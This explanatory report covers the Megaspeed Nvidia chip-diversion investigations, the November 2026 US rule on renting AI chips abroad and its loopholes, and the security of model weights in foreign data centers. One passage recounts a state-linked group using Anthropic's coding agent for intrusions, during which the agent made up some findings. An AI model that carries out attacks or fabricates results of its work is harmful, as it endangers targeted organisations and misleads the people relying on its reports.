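According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware, and that its imports did not seem to match what was running in its known data centers. Thairath, a Thai newspaper relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the imports were worth many thousands of times the company's cash on hand and that Megaspeed had not explained where the money came from. Both could have innocent explanations, since cloud companies often buy servers with customers' or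 lenders' money and store them until a building is ready, but a seller should still ask about them.

The Times investigation alleged that Megaspeed either made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. These acts are very different in law because a customer who rents a chip in Malaysia never receives it. Megaspeed denied all the allegations, and Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

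### Two investigations of one company

Two official accounts give the main dates. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) on November 12, and the US Department of Justice posted *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) on November 17.

- **2024:** Commerce notices suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opens an investigation into possible export violations.
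- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs service open their own investigation, into possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On June 24, BIS agents carry out a check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore's police interview her the same day and impound her passport. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
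- **February 2026:** Singapore's police conclude that they have too little evidence to show that she committed an offense over the declarations. They also conclude that she knowingly gave them inaccurate information to downplay her role at Megaspeed. They give her a "stern warning", return her passport and bar her from coming back.

The American statement calls the June check an "enforcement action", while Singapore calls it voluntary. Singapore also says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through the check, although Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024. Singapore's description is probably more accurate, because BIS agents have no police powers in Singapore.

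Singapore's police also struggled to get evidence. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to find out whether they had then gone elsewhere. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Super Micro gave limited cooperation. It also says Singapore asked US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and repeatedly from September, but received little. The American statement, posted five days later, doesn't mention this complaint. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in the country since it began.

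Accounts differ on how the case passed to the Justice Department. On November 9, 2026, the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). A Taiwanese news report added that the lawyer had said senior Commerce officials consented (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Commerce replied that these officials had neither interfered nor told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes reported that the Justice Department had asked for the case (*U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026).

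A request from the Justice Department would make the transfer look fairly routine, since BIS can impose civil penalties but can't prosecute. It is also normal for a supplier's lawyer to speak to investigators who have asked for the supplier's records. No one has proved that the contact changed the course of the case.

### The disclosures of November 2026

By November 8, 2026, the New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang to collect information. ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly proved this. Nvidia's board announced an independent inquiry on November 8, and the company said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or national security had been compromised.

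Beijing denied the allegation, and the Justice Department had not determined whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, as 黃 reported on November 17. Singapore said it had never investigated her for espionage, so its decision not to prosecute her is not evidence for or against the allegation. Mollman (2026) wrote on November 19, in *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal*, that no public evidence had established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia's technology had been improperly transferred.

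Megaspeed promised to cooperate with US authorities, according to the Associated Press's *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026), published on November 12. Three days later, the company said that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025, and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. It called the reports' assertions "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), a blog post relaying CNBC.

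Jensen Huang resigned amid the reports. Nvidia's board publicly ruled out his return on November 17 but reinstated him on November 23. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board said his return posed no national security risk, citing input from the US government.

The Justice Department's input on Jensen Huang seems to have rested on a narrow inquiry. President Trump said the department had investigated and cleared Huang, but Vice President Vance said on November 25 that officials had told him there was no investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Vance Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Not Investigated by Justice Department* (2026). Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) reported the same day that Attorney General Todd Blanche had relied on the investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed, which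 had turned up no evidence that Huang was working for China or had deliberately passed it sensitive technology. But both investigations were of Nvidia's customers, and an investigator tracing servers through Malaysia might never look into what a supplier's chief executive had said to a customer.

California opened a separate inquiry on November 19. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed Nvidia to learn whether chips or confidential information had reached China and whether the company had misled investors about the risk, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia* (2026). Although a state can't enforce the EAR, it can penalize a company for misleading its shareholders.

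### What Jensen Huang told Congress

House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said afterward that Huang's answers showed "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

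Jensen Huang appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He also said he had not believed that she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy, or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said he had never received a "defensive" briefing about her, in which US officials would have warned him that a foreign service might be targeting him.

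At the hearing, Jensen Huang accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Three days later, Blanche said in television interviews that the Justice Department had no evidence of crimes by Nvidia or its chief executive and that neither was a target. He also said that new evidence could change this (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*). The chairman of the House's China committee called Huang not credible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*).

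Senators also want to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The banking committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

On December 8, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the Super Micro case. They allege that he used companies he owned to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with military ties, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also say that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. The indictment is the most detailed public allegation that Megaspeed took part in diversion, but no court has tested it.

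### Which weakness would each claim show?

Some of the claims could turn out to be true and others false, and each would call for a different remedy.

| Claim | Position on December 8, 2026 | Weakness it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped send chips to China | Alleged in an indictment of other people; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | Weak customer checks |
| Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened | Reported by the New York Times; Commerce denies interference | Slow enforcement, open to influence |
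| Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang | US officials' reported belief; Beijing denies it, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy | Access to executives, which no license condition covers |
| A Chinese company controlled Megaspeed | Part of the US inquiry; Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China | Poor checks on ownership |
| Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips | Alleged; possibly lawful | A gap in the law |

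**Customer checks.** Megaspeed's short history, Chinese origins and unexplained funding were all reasons for caution. It isn't publicly known which of these Nvidia had noticed before June 2025. Jensen Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Under the EAR, however, knowledge also includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, or deliberately avoiding the facts. Even if his statement is true, it leaves open whether Nvidia should have asked more. The House chairman's phrase "willful blindness" raises the same issue, though it is a politician's judgment and not a legal finding.

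Nvidia's "no sell" list is also limited because it binds only Nvidia. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. If Shao did order servers through his own companies, a supplier that searched its records for Megaspeed's name would not have found those orders.

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have bound every seller. To list a company, it needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities that threaten US national security. Yet Megaspeed was not on the list on November 10, 2026, more than 16 months after the check in Singapore. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since June 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions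 on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

In the US Department of Justice statement, the departments defend their record by noting that the administration has charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations. Criminal cases are slow for good reasons, since prosecutors must prove them beyond reasonable doubt and much of the evidence here is in Asia. But because the Entity List exists partly to let BIS act before prosecutors can prove a case, the delay in listing Megaspeed is, on the public record, harder to justify than the delay in charging it.

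People with US security clearances must report close foreign contacts, but an export license doesn't require this of a chip company's leaders. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would apply if an executive explained controlled technology to a foreign national, even in conversation. They generally wouldn't apply to sales plans, supply forecasts or lobbying strategy, though a foreign intelligence service would want all of these.

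Jensen Huang did not report the relationship, according to *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). By his account, the government didn't warn him either, although the New York Times had written in October 2025 that he socialized with a Megaspeed executive. Closeness to a customer could also make a company's compliance staff reluctant to question that customer, but neither his testimony nor the official statements show that this happened at Nvidia.

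Nvidia's remedies are internal. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told senators that the company had created a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its chief security officer would report directly to him. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. This is probably the most useful of the changes for a case like this one, because the committee's members can examine Huang's own contacts, something his subordinates might hesitate to do.

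On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the banking committee's Republican chairman, complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He spoke of "workarounds" to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote use did not necessarily violate them. Until November 2026, BIS had no general license requirement for renting out computing power, so a Singapore company could probably rent lawfully bought chips to an ordinary Chinese business. But BIS guidance of May 2025 warned that a license might be necessary if a seller or cloud provider knew that the customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

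The main legal question is who controlled Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent company was in China, shipping Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed required a license, even if they never left Malaysia. The split from 7Road may have ended Chinese control or merely hidden it. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes Alice Huang as a Hong Kong resident and one of the company's key controllers. But the rule refers to a parent company's headquarters, and it is unclear how it applies to a person who controls a company directly. If investigators find no Chinese parent, much of the rental business that angered senators may have been legal.

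## Can a license control computing power rented abroad?

A Chinese company that wanted a thousand of Nvidia's best chips in 2025 could usually rent them in Malaysia without anyone applying for a US license. BIS regarded renting as a service, not an export. Since November 19, 2026, an interim final rule has required a license for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, wherever the data center is. The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion.

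### Why renting was not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip itself stays where it is when a customer rents it. BIS took a similar view of software: letting a foreign customer download a controlled program was an export, but letting the customer use it only on the provider's server was not.

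Not requiring a license for rented computing power made sense in 2009, when most cloud customers rented ordinary processors. It fit poorly with the October 2022 controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced because of what a chip's computing power can do. A Beijing company needed a license to put an H100 in its own building but not to use the same chip in Malaysia. In January 2026, BIS made a list of remote users a condition of H200 licenses for China. But a Malaysian data center with no Chinese parent needed no license, so BIS had no license application to attach that condition to.

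The Remote Access Security Act would address the problem more directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by December 4, when *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it as upcoming legislation.

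Reuters reported on November 12 that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas computing capacity and that other companies had asked data center operators about reserving it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters's three unnamed sources said the companies feared that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would help the bill.

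The administration acted before the Senate did. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were already working on it in August, so the Megaspeed disclosures did not start the rule, though they may have sped it up.

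The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but, unusually, did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order makes "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and process the applications.

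### What the new control requires

The rule regulates the chips rather than renting itself, through a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will review applications case by case.

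Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 H200s to an operator in Norway, which will rent them all to the Irish subsidiary of a Beijing company. The chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, and the subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent. If the server maker knows the plan, it needs a license. If the operator instead plans to rent only 500 to the subsidiary and the rest to Norwegian firms, the Chinese share is 7.9 million TPP and the new section doesn't apply.

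The server maker can't avoid the rule by not asking, since deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge here too. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

The rule also covers later changes. If the Norwegian operator starts with 500 chips for the Irish subsidiary and adds 300 more after a year, the total rises to 12.7 million TPP. The EAR count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. BIS can therefore treat the larger contract as a transfer and require the operator to get a license, even though no chip has moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, so it also covers an operator that bought its servers secondhand.

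Building the chips into foreign equipment doesn't avoid control either. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product usually escapes control if American content makes up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on that rule here once they know of the prohibited use.

Under the rule, "linked data centers" also count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

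It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. Wiley describes the 12 million TPP as computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, an operator could rent 700 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license, about ten times the total that a combined limit would allow. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule aggregates computing power.

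One large category of work, "commercial recommender systems", needs no license. These systems choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and video apps with many foreign users, but it depends on what a customer does with the chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese sister app and trains large language models, could use the same servers for both recommendations and model training.

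Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. That period ends on February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. Some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect can be completed without a new license until December 21.

Under the rule, operators that miss the February deadline may "face future export restrictions," but the rule does not mention fines. One likely reason for this oddly mild penalty is that an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use, which leaves BIS little to regulate except the operator's next order of chips.

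### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and one more takes the total over 12 million. Since H200s usually come in servers of eight, an operator could rent 94 full servers to a Chinese customer without a license, but not 95. The same calculation gives far fewer of the newer GB300s:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Their combined speed at 8 bits, in operations per second |
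|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.5 quintillion |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 1.5 quintillion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.0 quintillion |

The GB300's TPP is calculated from its speed at 4-bit arithmetic. A customer who trains at 8 bits therefore gets a third less computing power from 200 GB300s than from 757 H200s, although both quantities are just within the limit. The rule is strictest on the newest chips, unless the customer can make good use of 4-bit arithmetic.

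A customer with 757 H200s, just under the threshold, could repeat the whole training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H200, and dividing by 757 gives roughly 3,700 hours. With 200 GB300s at 8 bits, the run would take more than seven months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in about two months. Its chip-hour figure leaves out earlier experiments, which can use a lot of computing power.

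DeepSeek-V3 was impressive in December 2024, but it is now two years old. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had about 300 times as many chips as the number of H200s the threshold allows. A Chinese developer limited to one data center at the threshold could train small models and adapt existing ones, but not train a new model at the scale of the leading American companies.

The same chips can do more when used to run models. V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. One server of eight H200s has over 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so each of the 94 servers could hold a copy. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that its public chatbot and its service for developers used an average of about 227 H800 servers. A single data center under the threshold could have handled around two fifths of that work.

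The limit is strict compared with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have let a buyer in many countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year as a low-risk quantity, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. This is about 1,700 H200s, more than twice the new threshold. But the allowance was for buyers outside China, so one would expect a lower limit for Chinese customers.

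The threshold looks small beside what BIS has allowed into China itself. By May 2026 it had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance alone, about 100 times the number of H200s that a Chinese company can now rent at one site without a license. BIS could say that it reviewed the ByteDance sale and that the new rule only requires a similar review for rentals. But BIS is also inconsistent in how it treats Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It presumes it will refuse a license to a subsidiary that wants to own H200s, but promises case-by-case review to one that wants to rent them.

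### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the size of the shipment and even if there is no known Chinese customer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could put companies that take part in it on the Entity List.

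The country requirement excludes chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for one. The exclusion covers only that requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent 1,000 of those H200s to a Chinese developer.

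This part of the rule may do more against smuggling than against renting. Previously, a front company in Kuala Lumpur could order servers without official review. Now its supplier must apply for a license, and reviewers can refuse a company that has a suspicious record or no plausible use for the chips. This depends on whether BIS can check a large number of new applications, many of them from honest businesses, with very few officers in the region. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country, at least until the Secretary adds it.

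### Ways around the remote-access control

A Chinese developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators. If the sites aren't linked, none of the operators needs a license. Training one model across these sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data, and connections between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. Researchers are reducing that obstacle. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team published DiLoCo, a method for training small language models on separate groups of chips that exchange data 500 times less often. It is also unclear whether sites run by unrelated operators count as linked if the customer connects them with its own software, and the operators might never know.

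Inference is easy to split across sites, since each user's request can go to a different one. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may respond by training in China and running their models overseas. They would then train on Chinese, smuggled or licensed chips and rent many smaller clusters abroad to serve customers. The rule would still make training harder, which seems to be its main purpose.

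A data center operator knows how many chips each customer rents, because that determines the bill, but may not know who is behind the customer. A Singapore reseller could lease 2,000 chips in its own name and pass the access on to a developer in Hangzhou. The rule covers this kind of indirect access, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the arrangement. A front customer is also easier to set up than a smuggling operation, because nobody has to relabel crates or forge customs declarations, and it can disappear as soon as the operator starts asking about it.

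Ownership can also change openly. If a start-up really moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent, the headquarters test no longer covers it, even if it keeps most of its engineers. BIS could restrict it only under other rules, for example if it worked for a Chinese military user.

Section 744.24 depends on knowledge, and the exporter often knows the least about who will rent the chips. An operator may promise a server maker that it has no Chinese customers, then sign one a year later. The duty to get a license then falls on the operator, which may have no office or assets in the United States. BIS can threaten to cut off the operator's chip supply, which a growing cloud company would take seriously, but the threat matters much less to an owner who plans to earn as much as possible from one set of servers and then close.

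Operators will find the recommender exemption even harder to police. Many rent out whole servers and can't see what the customer runs on them. A customer could use the servers for a shopping app during the day and to train a language model at night.

Chinese companies could avoid the rule in practice by building foreign data centers with Huawei's Ascend processors. BIS claims some authority over those chips too. It warned in May 2025 that they had probably been made in violation of US rules, so using them could itself be a violation. But there is no American supplier whose shipments BIS could stop. For now, supply limits this option, because Huawei can make relatively few of these chips and Chinese customers want most of them.

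The most surprising gap is in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data center and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export, and a transfer between two users in the United States isn't an in-country transfer under the EAR. The Remote Access Security Act would add most here, because its authority would not depend on a chip crossing a border. American investigators can at least subpoena the owner of a data center in Texas, which they can't easily do in Malaysia.

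### Objections from industry and lawyers

The rule affected business before any license decision. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Korean news site Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told customers there that they could not fill existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

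That figure is a poor measure of the rule's cost because some of the lost business must be rentals to Chinese developers, which the government wants to stop, and some is only delayed. The halt in shipments is a stronger objection because it also affects a Thai hospital or an Indonesian bank that wants computing power from a local company. If BIS is slow to decide on the licenses, these customers may turn to American cloud companies, which don't have to wait, or to Chinese suppliers.

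BIS responds that it supports the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate purposes and is only aligning the rules on remote access with those on shipments. The exemptions for recommender systems and American companies reduce the burden, but they do little for honest local operators in the five countries, who now need permission for every advanced chip because of what others did.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has given no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. It also raises the question of how much of the problem requires new licenses and how much BIS could solve by enforcing the old rules better. The rule's only stated reason is that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS may have evidence from intelligence or open investigations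 that it can't publish, but then the affected countries can't contest it.

The gap between Malaysia's customs records and China's is good public evidence for including Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues analyzed trade data that also support including Indonesia. They found that servers from the two countries had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which they think only AI servers could explain. They also found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records with China. Part of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. The public case for including Brazil is much less clear.

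The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data center deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators had relied for years on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now considers some of those deals to have been illegal all along, companies could face penalties for a service they had good reason to think was outside the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says a license was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. On a broad reading, "for" could cover chips exported to a data center that a Malaysian company owned but built to order for a single Chinese tenant. That reading is plausible if the tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them, but it is hard to apply to an ordinary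 cloud company that rented spare capacity to a Chinese customer by the hour. The 90-day deadline also suggests that the government did not regard all such services as violations, since it would be odd to let violations continue for another three months.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, only 29 days before existing operators need their licenses. Many operators will therefore have to apply, or drop their Chinese customers, before BIS can publish a correction, even if it accepts that the threshold or the list of countries is wrong.

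## Can foreign data centers keep American models from being stolen?

The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that use American chips abroad. When American companies run American models in the same data centers, there is also a risk of theft, because an intruder could copy a model without moving any chips. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Security conditions can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but nobody has shown that they can keep out the best intelligence services, either in the UAE or in the United States.

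### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the main target for theft. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that rivals can often read about a model's basic design or work it out, which may be much easier than training new weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, but still needs chips to run the model.

How much a thief gains by stealing a model depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of its hacking ability by the British and American governments. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models managed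 it on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, as a thief would, so the comparison is a good guide to what a thief would gain.

The prompts that customers send can matter more to a spy than the model does. They may include a bank's source code or a ministry's draft negotiating position. If a company trains models at a foreign data center, an intruder there could also learn its training methods from its code, its choice of data and its records of failed experiments. Training at home and only running finished models abroad exposes much less of this information.

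### How a copy gets out

The simplest way to steal a model is through an insider. A system administrator may be able to read the model's files directly, and a contractor who replaces failed parts can get close to the machines.

Anyone with physical access can also attack the hardware. Operators encrypt weights on disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Nvidia's recent chips have a "confidential computing" mode that is meant to hide the data even from the server's operator. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue described an attack, TEE.fail, that defeated the equivalent protection in Intel and AMD processors, on which Nvidia's mode partly relies. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack requires physical access to the server, so the risk depends heavily on who runs the data center.

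Hackers can work from another country, and AI has reduced the labor they need. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent made up some of its findings.

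A host government can order a local company to give it access to the data center, or it can pressure employees who live in the country, so it may not need to break in. Because this might be legal there, an operator's promise to obey US license conditions offers limited protection.

Copying a model can be quick. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, or about 5,400 gigabits, so transferring them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take nine minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take just over six days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, since it leaves room for roughly 300,000 word fragments per second, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

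### The Validated End User program

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first security conditions designed for foreign AI data centers on October 2, 2024, when it opened its Validated End User program to them. Once BIS approves a recipient, suppliers can ship to it without a separate license each time. Data centers could apply from any country where the chips needed a license, except countries in Country Group D:5. BIS expected only about ten applications.

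An applicant had to describe:

- its guards, entry restrictions and round-the-clock monitoring
- how it screens staff and controls what they can reach, physically and over the network
- its cybersecurity plan, including compliance with standards from NIST, the US standards agency
- its current and potential customers, and any dealings with companies on US restricted lists
- its network, its suppliers and how it would report an incident

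The host government also had to assure Washington that the chips would be used safely and securely. Once approved, the operator had to report twice a year on which chips it held, when they arrived, how they were being used and for whom. American officials could inspect the records on site. BIS could also bar people working for countries of concern from access, and it could revoke the operator's status.

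This is far more than the January 2026 policy requires of H200 buyers in China. But the inventory reports are aimed at chip diversion and would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because every chip would still be in its rack. Revoking the operator's status would stop later shipments but would not recover the copy. The cybersecurity plan is the part that protects model weights, and the published rule left its details to the applicant and the reviewers.

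### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send abroad the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open weights and foreign customers' use of a model over a network. BIS thought there was some risk of theft even at an approved company in an allied country, but it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers there.

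Companies from 18 close allies, not including the UAE or Saudi Arabia, could receive chips and weights under an exception to the license requirement. Most other countries could each import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s, in addition to small orders and shipments to validated companies.

BIS split validated status into two kinds. A company from the United States or a close ally could get "universal" status and build in many countries if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other country. Other companies could seek "national" status for one country, with a cap on chips. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, both kinds required significant physical and cyber security controls. These controls were more specific than the 2024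 ones and built on FedRAMP High, the standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.

FDD, a Washington think tank, told BIS in May 2025 that the standards should also cover outside contractors and connected systems, because Chinese hackers had targeted both. The criticism is sensible, since an intruder will look for the supplier with the weakest security.

These standards were never tested. The baseline security obligations were due to start on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. But Commerce announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of Congress. A year after the announcement, GAO ruled that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule under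 the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. The Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when GAO ruled, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

BIS drafted a replacement and sent it to the White House for review as a final rule on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) in Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The weights classification stayed in the regulations until November, so the only general control on exporting American weights had no effect for 18 months.

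### The Gulf agreements

The administration relied on individual deals instead, the largest with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The main Emirati company involved is G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. The table lists what the companies and the Commerce Department had announced by November 2025.

| Project | Scale | Who runs the site |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Licenses for the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100s | Microsoft, with G42 as a partner |
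| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt planned, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | G42 builds it; OpenAI and Oracle operate it |
| G42's own purchases | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | G42 |
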